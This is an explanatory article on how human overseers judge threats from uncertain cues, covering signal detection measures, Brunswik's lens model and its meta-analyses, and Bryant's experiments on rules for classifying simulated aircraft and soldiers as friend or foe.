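# How human overseers judge threats from uncertain cues in automated monitoring

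## What does it mean to judge a threat from uncertain cues?

Judging a threat from uncertain cues means deciding whether something dangerous is present when no single sign is conclusive. Air defence crews do this with radar contacts, baggage screeners with X-ray images, security analysts with network alerts, and people who supervise AI systems with outputs that may be wrong or harmful. In many of these jobs, a machine scans the data first and a person decides what to do about whatever it flags. Most of what researchers know about these decisions comes from the psychology of judgement, which studies how people reach conclusions from imperfect evidence, and from human factors, which studies how people work with machines.

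A sailor at a warship's console sees an unidentified aircraft on the radar screen, and the monitoring software has raised an alert. The sailor can check four cues. The aircraft came from the direction of a friendly country, which suggests a friend. The other three cues suggest an enemy: the aircraft is flying low, it is outside the commercial air lanes, and it has sent no valid reply to the ship's identification signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft normally answer automatically. But a friendly aircraft's transponder, which sends the reply, can break, and its pilot can stray from the route, so the sailor has to call the aircraft a threat or let it pass without being certain.

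The sailor is an *overseer*, a person who watches an automated system or its alerts and decides whether to act. The software is an *automated monitor*, which watches for threats and reports, scores or flags them. Each of the four signs is a *cue*, something observable that is statistically related to whether a threat is present. The *true state* is whether the aircraft is hostile, which the sailor may learn only later, or never.

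These cues resemble those real crews use. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) reviewed studies of US Navy air defence staff and listed 18 cues. Staff typically used between 6 and 13 of them for any one aircraft. The six most heavily weighted cues included origin, the reply to the identification signal, altitude and closeness to an air lane.

We can illustrate how much uncertainty four such cues leave by using the cue reliabilities in Bryant (2009), *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification*. In these experiments for Canada's defence research agency, volunteers learned to sort simulated aircraft into friends and foes. Bryant fixed the reliability of each cue in advance. The best cue took a certain value in 90% of friends and only 10% of foes, and the splits for the other three were 80/20, 70/30 and 60/40. Suppose, for illustration, that the sailor's cues are equally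 reliable: 90/10 for origin, 80/20 for the missing reply, 70/30 for low altitude and 60/40 for being outside the lanes. Suppose also that friends and foes are equally common and that the cues are independent. Using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, we can multiply the odds from each cue. The odds that the aircraft is a friend are 9 (origin) × 1/4 (missing reply) × 3/7 (low altitude) × 2/3 (outside the lanes), or about 0.64 to 1, so the probability that it is a foe is about 61%.

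So the three weaker cues together outweigh the strong one, and a sailor who used all four perfectly would call the aircraft a threat. With contacts like this one, that sailor would still be wrong about 39 times in 100, and no amount of skill at reading these four cues would remove those errors.

### Four possible outcomes

The overseer can say "threat" or "no threat", and either answer can be right or wrong. That gives four outcomes.

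| | A threat is present | No threat is present |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer says "threat" | Hit | False alarm |
| Overseer says "no threat" | Miss | Correct rejection |

False alarms and misses have very different consequences. Liebhaber and Feher trace the US Navy's interest in decision aids to two incidents in the late 1980s. The crew of the USS Vincennes identified a non-threat as a threat (a false alarm), and the crew of the USS Stark failed to identify a real threat (a miss).

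Two numbers are enough to describe an overseer's record. The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that the overseer calls threats. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the overseer calls threats. The remaining real threats are misses, and the remaining harmless cases are correct rejections, so an overseer with a hit rate of 84% has a miss rate of 16%.

The same categories apply when people monitor an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its outputs or use create risk, and it describes the monitoring as a signal detection task. A hit is catching a faulty output, and a false alarm is overriding a sound one. Cues include an output that breaks a rule of the field, a low confidence score, and a case unlike those in the system's training data.

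### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

An overseer who called every contact a threat would never miss one, so a high hit rate alone does not show skill. Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell threats from non-threats and their readiness to say "threat".

The theory assumes that the overseer combines the cues into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence for a threat, and says "threat" whenever that quantity is high enough. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example where the quantity is visible. A psychologist scores a child on a behaviour checklist and diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder if the score is 10 or more. The score is the evidence and 10 is the threshold. The sailor also compares the evidence with a threshold, but the evidence is a private impression of how suspicious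 the aircraft seems.

Threats produce stronger evidence than non-threats on average, but the evidence varies within each group because some attackers look innocent, some harmless aircraft look suspicious, and the overseer's attention drifts. On a graph, the evidence from non-threats forms one bell curve, and the evidence from threats forms another that is further to the right and overlaps the first. The overseer's threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the overseer judges anything to the right of it to be a threat. The hit rate is the share of the threat curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the non-threat curve there. Moving the line to the left catches more threats but raises more false alarms. The overseer can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the curves overlap less, which takes better cues or a better reading of them.

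Two measures follow from this picture. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *decision threshold*, written c, is the distance of the line from the neutral point where the curves cross. (Signal detection papers call this threshold the "criterion".) Anyone with the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can calculate both:

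d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% is at the middle, so its z is 0. For 84%, z is about +1, for 16% about −1, and for 2.3% about −2. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell threats from non-threats. The overseer is inclined to say "threat" if c is negative and reluctant to if c is positive.

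In a hypothetical example, overseer A catches 84% of threats and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless contacts, so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½ (1 − 1) = 0. Overseer B catches 50% of threats and raises false alarms on 2.3% of harmless contacts, so d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½ (0 − 2) = 1. The table adds overseer C, whose figures come from Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Share correct if half the contacts are threats |
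|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | +1 | 74% |
| C | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 81% |

All three are equally good at telling threats from non-threats. Shown one threat and one harmless contact side by side, each would pick out the threat about 92% of the time. But a supervisor would promote C based on misses, B based on false alarms, and A based on correct answers. More generally, Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the percentage correct all depend on both sensitivity and the threshold.

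Confusing the two matters because they call for different remedies. If B misses too many threats, B needs to act on weaker evidence rather than train further in reading the cues, at least at first. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved and not because they have stopped seeing the faults. In the 1940s, radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they had different thresholds. The profession responded by having radiologists read every image once with a low threshold and then reread the positive ones with a high one.

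The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the *base rate*, the share of cases in which a threat is really present. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which deals with how responsibility divides between people and machines, gives the human and the automated module separate sensitivities and thresholds. An alert on the sailor's screen therefore means that the module has already classified uncertain evidence as a threat, and its designers may have set it to go off very readily.

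An alert or a recommendation can also move the overseer's threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on what came with the recommendation. The type of help had no significant effect on d′, but this result is less reliable than the shift in c because each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test.

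Small numbers often cause problems for these measures. An overseer who catches four threats out of four has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers adjust the rate. One method adds half a hit and one extra trial, which turns four out of four into 90%. A more common method counts three and a half hits out of four, or 87.5%. When a study contains few threats, part of the d′ it reports comes from the adjustment.

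A deeper problem is that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov particularly doubt the assumption of equal width, and testing it requires graded answers, such as ratings of how likely each contact is to be hostile, rather than simple yes-or-no answers. If the widths differ, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity, so a small difference in d′ between two groups with very different thresholds is weak evidence that one group discriminates better.

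### Intuitive and analytic judgement

Signal detection theory describes how accurate a judgement is, but not how the person reached it. The sailor might glance at the screen and feel at once that something is wrong, or might go down the list of cues and work out the odds. Psychologists call these intuition and analysis. In *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) complained that researchers almost never explain what they mean by intuition and tend to define it as whatever analysis is not. They proposed a list of features for both, most of which an experimenter can check.

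| Feature | Intuitive judgement | Analytic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow, sometimes hours or days |
| Conscious control | Low | High |
| Ability to explain | Little awareness of how the answer came about | Can describe the steps |
| Errors | Spread in a bell curve around the right answer | Few, but large |
| Confidence | In the answer more than the method | In the method more than the answer |

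The row on errors is the least obvious. Someone who estimates by eye how soon an aircraft will reach the ship will usually be a little off. Dividing distance by speed gives exactly the right answer unless the person misplaces a decimal point, which makes it wrong by a factor of ten. Averaging the errors could hide this difference, and in judging threats, a rare enormous error may matter more than many small ones.

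Using few cues does not make a judgement intuitive. Bryant discusses a proposal by the psychologists Glöckner and Betsch that picking out one cue and applying a rule to it is deliberate, whereas the mind may blend many cues automatically, much as vision blends many hints about depth into one scene. In Glöckner and Betsch's experiments, people combined weighted cues very quickly, provided that they could look at all the information freely.

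Researchers disagree about whether intuition and analysis are separate systems. Bryant cites Ashby and colleagues, who argue that people have a deliberate system for learning explicit rules and an automatic one for learning to blend uncertain cues. Their evidence is that a distracting second task badly disrupts learning rules but barely affects learning to blend cues. Bryant (2010), in *Combat Identification Decision Making*, tried a second task in friend-or-foe classification, with mixed results. He took his two experiments to suggest that simple rules and rules that weigh several cues belong to different systems, but the second task did not seem to change which kind of rule people used. If simple rules draw on a limited deliberate capacity, the second task should have pushed people away from them.

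Hammond and colleagues place intuition and analysis at the ends of a continuum rather than dividing them into two systems. Most everyday thinking, which they call quasi-rational, falls in between. In their view, the sailor who has a hunch and then checks two of the cues is using a mixture of both, and it is useful to measure where that mixture falls on the continuum. The features in the table are useful under either view, since a researcher can time a judgement or ask for an explanation of it without first deciding how many systems the mind has.

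### What researchers ask about overseers

Much of the research is about how people use cues. Gaube and colleagues point out that a relevant cue has to be available to the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure at any of these steps results in the same missed threat. Psychologists study the last step with the lens model, which compares how much each cue influences a person's judgement with how well that cue predicts the true state.

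In a second line of work, researchers study whether information fits the way people judge. The sailor's four cues could appear as a column of readings, which people must read one at a time, or as a picture they can grasp at a glance. Hammond and colleagues predicted that the features of a task would push people towards intuition or analysis, and that accuracy would depend partly on how well a person's way of judging matched the task. If they are right, a designer can make an overseer more or less accurate by changing only how the information is displayed.

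The calculation that put the sailor's aircraft at 61% does not show that analysis is more accurate than intuition, because it used exact reliabilities that Bryant had built into his simulation and that nobody on a ship has. Hammond and colleagues object in principle to scoring people's intuitions against a formal model, since intuition can then at best match the model. A fair comparison has the same person judge in both ways and scores both sets of judgements against the true state.

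## How is accuracy with uncertain cues measured and explained?

Psychologists often use the lens model to score people's judgements against the true state and to find out why they go wrong. Egon Brunswik developed the model in the 1940s and 1950s, starting from the fact that people cannot directly observe most of what they have to judge. The sailor at the warship's console can see an altitude, a course and a missing reply, but not hostility. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the true state and the person's judgement, through which the person looks at the world.

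*Cue validity* is how strongly a cue is related to the true state, and *cue weight* is how strongly it influences the judgement. *Achievement* is the correlation, across many cases, between a person's judgements and the true state. It is 1 if the judgements track the true state perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. In Brunswik's account, people judge well when they give the most weight to the most valid cues.

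People can judge accurately from several cues even when no single cue is reliable. Suppose an aircraft offers five independent cues, each of which points to the right answer 70% of the time. A person who follows the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If bad weather hides any two of the cues, the majority of the other three will still be right 78% of the time. Brunswik called this use of one cue in place of another *vicarious functioning*, and Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, quote his opinion that it may be the most basic principle of behaviour. Real cues often overlap. For example, an aircraft that has strayed off course may also be at an odd altitude. Overlapping cues tend to be wrong together, so combining them improves accuracy less, but losing one also reduces accuracy less.

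### The lens model equation

In the 1960s, psychologists turned Brunswik's picture into an equation. A researcher might have the sailor rate 100 contacts for hostility on a scale from 0 to 100, and record the cues and the true state for each one. The researcher then fits two linear models, which are formulas that multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One uses the weights that best predict the true state, and the other uses the weights that best reproduce the sailor's ratings. Comparing the two models gives four numbers that together determine achievement, written r_a:

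r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

| Term | What it measures | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| R_e | Predictability of the environment | Correlation between the true state and the first model's predictions |
| R_s | Consistency of the judge | Correlation between the person's judgements and the second model's predictions |
| G | Match of cue weights to cue validities | Correlation between the two models' predictions |
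| C | Knowledge the linear models miss | Correlation between the two models' errors |

Suppose that R_e is 0.80, R_s is 0.70, G is 0.90 and C is 0. The sailor's achievement is then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 0.50. If the sailor applied the same slightly wrong weights with perfect consistency, R_s would be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.72. Perfect weights applied as inconsistently as before would raise it only to 0.56. With perfect weights and perfect consistency, achievement would reach 0.80, the highest possible from weighting and adding these cues.

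The second half of the equation matters when the sailor knows something that neither linear model contains. For example, the sailor might know that low altitude is suspicious only outside the air lanes, or might have noticed a cue that the researcher left out. If such knowledge made C equal to 0.20, the second half would add 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.71, or about 0.09, and bring achievement to 0.59.

R_s is an imperfect measure of consistency. Someone who applied a complicated rule identically every time would still get an R_s below 1, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce the rule. A more direct test is to show people the same case twice. The Brunswik Society (2025) notes that people often judge identical cues differently, and that the uncertainty of the environment and the number of cues both affect how much their judgements vary. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment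 and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) bases some of its calculations on a review of professionals in several fields, whose first and second judgements of the same cases correlated at about 0.78 on average. Real inconsistency therefore probably explains a good part of why R_s falls below 1.

### Results across many studies

Many researchers have used the same equation, so others can pool their results. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 tasks from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions. In the working paper, achievement averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80, match 0.81 and C only 0.05.

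Achievement correlated most strongly with match (0.77), followed by consistency (0.52) and task predictability (0.40). People matched their weights to the cues less well when there were more cues, with G averaging 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three. The lower figure is the better guide to air defence, where staff typically use at least six cues. All the field studies in the sample also had more than three cues. In those studies, judges were more consistent when the task was more predictable, a pattern that did not appear in the laboratory.

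Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how accurate people would be if they applied their own weights with perfect consistency, which amounts to replacing each judge with a linear model of that judge. The models averaged 0.64, against 0.55 for the people, but for experts the gap was only 0.51 against 0.49. Experts had a mean C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, and a linear model of the judge discards the extra knowledge that C reflects. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, though their tasks were somewhat less predictable. After adjusting for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching weights to validities.

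Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 31 studies covering 49 tasks and found a mean achievement of only 0.39. Much of the difference between this and Karelaia and Hogarth's higher overall mean comes from feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, while most of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks allowed learning. In the tasks without learning, Karelaia and Hogarth's mean was 0.44. An overseer who seldom finds out whether a contact was hostile is more like the people in those tasks than the people who could learn.

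Kaufmann and colleagues compared professional fields. For the first four columns of results in the table below, they corrected only for the size of each study. The last column shows achievement after they also corrected for unreliable measurements and other distortions.

| Field (number of tasks) | Predictability | Consistency | Match | Achievement | Achievement, fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
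| Business (9) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Medicine (10) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Education (4) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Psychology (14) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Other (12) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| All (49) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Judges were least accurate in the psychology studies, which include several tasks that resemble threat judgement. In one study, 15 psychologists and 15 psychiatrists read the case material of 40 male patients and predicted who would be violent in the week after admission. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with what happened. In another, nine psychologists and nine case managers predicted which of 33 prison inmates would be violent within six months, and the correlation was −0.01. Six experienced polygraph interpreters reached 0.23 when they judged who was lying about a theft.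 By comparison, a group of two expert and two student weather forecasters reached 0.96 when they predicted the next day's maximum temperature.

Judges in psychology seem to have been less accurate because their weights matched the cues badly. In the table, they were about as consistent as other judges, and their tasks were nearly as predictable. Kaufmann and colleagues infer that psychologists need better knowledge of which cues matter. They may be right, but the two violence studies gave judges 17 to 19 cues and had only 33 to 40 cases. Even if 19 cues were unrelated to violence, a linear model fitted to 40 cases would show a predictability of about 0.70 on average by fitting chance patterns, unless the researcher adjusted for this. Judges would then get a low G for failing to match weights that were mostly noise.

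In *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, Leipold, Bröder and Schnuerch (2025) also question G, arguing that it can be very hard to interpret when researchers fit a separate model to each participant, as is usual. They propose a hierarchical model instead, which estimates all participants' weights together.

Kaufmann and colleagues' corrections also rest on assumptions. They assumed a reliability of 0.90 for judges in education and psychology studies that did not report it. Their attempt to adjust for unpublished studies lowered the achievement of business experts from 0.40 to 0.27, but they caution that the method needs more work on data this varied. They also probably overstate how much judges would gain from perfect consistency. They put the average gain at 0.07 before correction and 0.23 after it, but the larger figure appears to come from subtracting people's uncorrected accuracy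 (0.39) from the models' corrected accuracy (0.62). Using people's corrected accuracy (0.45) instead gives a gain of 0.17.

### When the true state is yes or no

An aircraft is either hostile or not, whereas a patient's survival time or tomorrow's temperature can take many values. The overseer's answer is often limited to yes or no as well. When both are binary, the correlation between them depends on how common threats are. Overseer A from the earlier example has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. With these rates, A's achievement is 0.68 if half of all contacts are threats but 0.18 if only one in 100 is, although A's d′ is the same in both cases.

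Achievement also changes with the decision threshold. Overseer B, with the same d′ as A but a higher threshold, has an achievement of 0.54 when half the contacts are threats. It is therefore risky to compare achievement between workplaces with different base rates or overseers with different thresholds. If few of the patients and inmates in the violence studies became violent, that alone would have lowered the correlations.

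Karelaia and Hogarth also object that the equation implicitly treats errors in either direction as equally bad, although misses and false alarms seldom are. Correlations also ignore constant bias, so a sailor who rated every contact 20 points too hostile would have the same achievement as one who rated them all correctly. For yes-or-no threats, it makes sense to use d′ and c to measure performance, and the lens model to work out which cues a person relies on and how consistently.

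### Judging moving contacts

In *Judgement and Decision Making in Dynamic Tasks*, Hammond (1988) complained that nearly all research on judgement had used static tasks, in which the case stays the same while the person thinks about it. But an aircraft's altitude and course change from minute to minute, so two overseers who assess it at different times see different cues. It is therefore unfair to score both against a single model of the environment.

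In *Modeling and analysis of a dynamic judgment task using a Lens Model*, Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues (2000) studied judgements in a simulated command-and-control task. They built a separate model of the environment for each participant, and each model changed over time. *Knowledge versus Execution in Dynamic Judgment Tasks*, also by Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues, describes a laboratory simulation of this kind, based on a warship's combat information centre, where the crew monitor contacts. The research was part of a programme on tactical decision making under stress.

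The participants had similar judgement policies, meaning that they gave the cues similar weights. Some did better than others mainly because they applied their policy more consistently, and differences in knowledge of the task explained much less. For example, if two hypothetical overseers both have a G of 0.90 in an environment with a predictability of 0.80, but one has a consistency of 0.90 and the other 0.60, their achievements are 0.65 and 0.43. Teaching the weaker one more about the cues would not address the inconsistency. Bisantz and colleagues concluded that training should include practice in applying a strategy consistently as well as knowledge of the task.

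This conclusion depends on R_s really measuring consistency, and at least one expert in a similar simulation was doing something that linear models could not describe. Rothrock and Kirlik (2003), in *Inferring rule-based strategies in dynamic judgment tasks*, reanalysed the data of the highest and lowest scorers in a simulated combat information centre. The highest scorer had a C of 1, the maximum, which means that the errors of the model of the judge perfectly matched those of the model of the environment. Rothrock and Kirlik used a computer search to find sets of if-then rules that reproduced each person's judgements with as few unnecessary rules as possible. They concluded that the top scorer was using rules that a weighted sum cannot represent, so anyone who looked only at that person's R_s could have mistaken skill for inconsistency.

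Researchers can also put an alerting algorithm on one side of the lens model. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003) did this in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* to see how closely people's judgements of aircraft collisions resembled those of possible automated systems.

### Adding time and learning

A linear model can predict someone's judgements well without showing how the person reached them. A sailor might check only one or two cues for each contact and choose different ones each time. The model would average these choices into a single set of weights, as if the sailor had considered every cue every time. Karelaia and Hogarth think this may explain why they found no higher achievement in tasks where the cues overlapped, although Brunswik's theory implies that overlap should help people because one cue can stand in for another.

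The equation also leaves out time. It cannot show whether a judgement took one second or ten, or at what point during training a person began to use the right cues. Scholten and colleagues tried to fill this gap by combining the lens model with the diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-way choices. In their *diffusion lens model*, the person first takes in the cues, which takes longer when there are more of them. Evidence then builds up, with random ups and downs, until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The average speed at which it builds up is the drift rate:

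drift rate = constant + responsiveness × validity of the cues shown

Validity means how strongly the whole set of cues on the screen points to one answer. Responsiveness is how far the person's thinking follows that validity. A complete beginner has a responsiveness of zero and guesses. Responsiveness should rise with experience, and answers should become faster and more accurate. The distance between the boundaries, which reflects the person's caution, can also change from trial to trial, as can the time spent on things unrelated to the cues, such as pressing a key.

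Scholten and colleagues fitted the model to data from two earlier experiments, with 98 and 160 participants. In each of 246 trials, a participant saw one, two or three faces out of a set of four and predicted an outcome, such as whether a witness was telling the truth or lying. Taken alone, the faces went with the positive outcome 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Participants did not know these rates at the start and learned from feedback after each trial on whether they had been right. Trustworthy-looking faces went with truth for some participants, but the experimenters reversed the pairing for others, so that the faces' appearance was misleading.

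In the first experiment, participants with the natural pairing took an average of 1.2 seconds to answer correctly when they saw one face and 1.9 seconds when they saw three. With the reversed pairing, they took 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. In the model, the estimated time needed to take in each additional face was about 0.15 seconds. Responsiveness rose during the session in every group, while caution fell. Responsiveness was generally lower with the reversed pairing, although the two groups had almost converged by the end in a version where people predicted wins and losses in a gamble. A cue's appearance can therefore make people slower to learn what it means, even when the feedback is accurate.

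The model fits these data well, but it describes learning without explaining it. Scholten and colleagues let responsiveness drift freely from trial to trial and did not specify how feedback changes it. They also gave the model the validity of each combination of faces as a single number, so it cannot show how much weight a person gave each face, which was the purpose of the original lens model. They did not compare the model with an alternative model of the response times.

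People were less accurate than the model predicted when two strong faces pointed in opposite directions and a weaker third face tipped the balance. One answer in these trials was right about 77% of the time, but people apparently had trouble seeing that the weak cue should decide the matter. The sailor has much the same problem with the aircraft, whose two strongest cues conflict.

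## How do people combine several cues when they classify a threat?

The origin of the sailor's aircraft points to a friend, and the other three cues point to an enemy. People can combine these cues in at least four ways, which do not all give the same answer. Bryant wrote them out as step-by-step rules for his experiments on classifying friends and foes.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is *take-the-best for classification*, or the best-cue rule. The sailor looks only at the most reliable cue available and gives the answer that usually goes with its value. Bryant adapted it from take-the-best, a rule for comparing two things, such as the sizes of two cities. Someone who uses take-the-best relies on the most reliable cue that differs between them.

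A sailor who counts cues treats them all equally and chooses the classification that most of them support, guessing if there is a tie. A sailor who weights and adds also chooses the classification with more support, but counts reliable cues more heavily. In Bryant's version, a cue that is right 90% of the time adds 0.9 to the classification it supports, and one that is right 60% of the time adds 0.6.

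The fourth rule is Bayes' theorem, which put the sailor's aircraft at 61% likely to be a foe. In Bryant's first set of contacts, the matching case is a drawing of an aircraft with an extended cockpit, a cone-shaped nose, swept wings and a flexed tail. These four features have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 among friends, and 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 among foes. Multiplying each set of probabilities gives 0.0216 for friends and 0.0336 for foes. So out of 10,000 friends and 10,000 foes, 216 friends and 336 foes would have all four features. Foes make up 336 of these 552 aircraft, or 61%.

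| Rule | Evidence for friend | Evidence for foe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cue | The best cue | Ignored | Friend |
| Counting | 1 cue | 3 cues | Foe |
| Weighting and adding | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1 | Foe |
| Bayes' theorem | 39% | 61% | Foe |

Unlike the best-cue rule, counting, weighting and Bayes' theorem are *compensatory rules*, which means that several weak cues can outweigh a strong one.

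When cues are independent, Bayes' theorem is equivalent to weighting the cues and adding them, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Each cue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. For cues that are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The weakest cue counts for less than a fifth as much as the best one, compared with two-thirds as much under Bryant's weighted rule. If the best and weakest cues point to a friend and the other two point to a foe, Bryant's rule gives a tie, 1.5 against 1.5, while Bayes' theorem gives a 59% chance that the contact is a friend.

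### How much does the best-cue rule lose?

The best-cue rule gives the less likely answer for the sailor's aircraft, but such contacts are rare. With Bryant's probabilities, the rule disagrees with Bayes' theorem only when all three weaker cues oppose the best one, which happens with 5.5% of contacts. Of all contacts, 2.2% are disagreements in which the best cue is right and 3.4% are ones in which it is wrong, so switching to Bayes' theorem would raise accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

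A rule's ceiling is the accuracy that someone who applied it perfectly would reach. The ceilings Bryant printed differ slightly from those calculated directly from his probabilities, and the table compares the two.

| Rule | Direct calculation | Printed, first experiment | Printed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cue | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Counting | 85.0% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Weighting and adding | 90.7% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
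| Bayes' theorem | 91.2% | 90.2% | 90.5% |

The printed 90.2% for Bayes' theorem is one percentage point too low as a general figure. One point is three contacts in a training set of 300, so the difference may come from rounding each pattern to a whole number of contacts. Either way, the best-cue rule performs almost as well as Bayes' theorem and beats counting cues by about five points.

The best-cue rule does well here because one cue is much better than the others. If that cue had been right 94% of the time instead of 90%, the other three together could never have outweighed it, and the rule would have given the same answer as Bayes' theorem for every contact. The rule does badly when cues are equally good. In the earlier example of five such cues, a person would be right 70% of the time by relying on one cue and 84% of the time by following the majority.

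The simple version of Bayes' theorem also has a weakness, because it multiplies the cues as if they were independent. Bryant generated his cues independently, but a real aircraft may be flying low and outside the air lanes for the same reason. If the sailor treated those two cues as one and kept only the stronger, the chance that the aircraft was a foe would fall from 61% to 51%.

These comparisons also assume that the enemy does not tamper with the cues. If every foe learned to fake the best cue, for example by approaching from a friendly country, a sailor who used the best-cue rule would miss them all. One who used Bayes' theorem with the old probabilities would catch about 34%, and one who counted cues would catch about 56%. Counting is the least accurate of the four rules in Bryant's task, but it would protect best against this trick because it gives the faked cue the least influence.

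### The case for simple rules

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists argue that people use simple rules because these are often good enough. They call the rules *fast and frugal heuristics* because they need little calculation and little information. For example, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a decision tree that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk. A doctor asks at most three yes-or-no questions, including whether the patient is older than 62.5 and whether the heart is beating unusually fast. The doctor may be able to classify the patient after the first question, and never has to weight the answers or add them up.

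In computer simulations that Bryant cites, take-the-best was about as accurate as linear regression, a standard statistical way of weighting cues, and used fewer cues. The simulations covered about 20 data sets from psychology, economics and other fields. The evidence that people use take-the-best is weaker. In studies that Bryant reviews, 40% of people used it when information was cheap and 60% when it was expensive. Many people looked up cues in an order that the rule does not allow.

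### What people did in Bryant's experiments

Bryant first tested the rules on threats in three experiments published in 2007. People learned to classify simulated aircraft on a radar screen from four cues. Among those who followed a recognisable rule, about half used the best cue and the rest used compensatory rules. Neither moderate time pressure nor making the cues seem less certain made much difference. In the third experiment, Bryant gave some people only four seconds per contact, which made it very hard to inspect all the cues. Most of these people used the best cue or guessed, while those with enough time generally used all the cues.

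In 2009, he ran two more experiments with 48 volunteers each. They classified 300 training contacts and learned after each answer whether they were right, but nobody told them how reliable the cues were. They then classified 100 test contacts without feedback. Everyone did this twice, with a different set of contacts each time. In the first experiment, the contacts were aircraft, shown as line drawings in one session and as tables of words in the other. In the second, they were pictures of soldiers, which people could look at during the test for up to 16 seconds each in one session but only half a second in the other.

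Bryant expected pictures, especially those shown briefly, to encourage people to use all the cues, because people could take them in at a glance. The table shows how many people he classified as using each rule.

| Condition | Best cue | Bayes' theorem | Counting | Weighting and adding | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, text | 17 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Aircraft, pictures | 23 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
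| Soldiers, up to 16 seconds | 19 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Soldiers, half a second | 21 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Neither pictures nor brief exposure had a significant effect. In both experiments, the best-cue rule fitted 40 of the 96 sessions, and compensatory rules fitted about half.

People were much less accurate than any of the rules. In the last 50 training contacts, they averaged about 80% with aircraft and 75% with soldiers, while even counting would have given them about 85%. A person who followed the best cue but misapplied it on one contact in eight would score 80%. Using Bayes' theorem instead of the best cue adds about one percentage point, so most of these people would have gained far more from applying either rule consistently.

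Feedback could hardly have shown participants which rule was better. In 300 training contacts, the best-cue rule and Bayes' theorem give different answers on about 17, and Bayes' theorem is right on about 10 of those. A participant would have seen the contact in the worked example about eight times, five times as a foe and three times as a friend.

### A noticeable cue and a valid cue

Bryant found a large, unexpected effect. He made two sets of soldiers using the same four cues: uniform, helmet, rifle and face covering. In one set, the uniform was the best cue, right 90% of the time. In the other set, the helmet was right 90% of the time and the uniform only 60%.

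| Most valid cue | Best cue | Bayes' theorem | Counting | Weighting and adding | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 35 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Helmet | 5 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The same 48 people saw both sets, and the best-cue rule was equally accurate in both. Yet 35 people used the rule when the uniform was the best cue, and only five used it when the helmet was.

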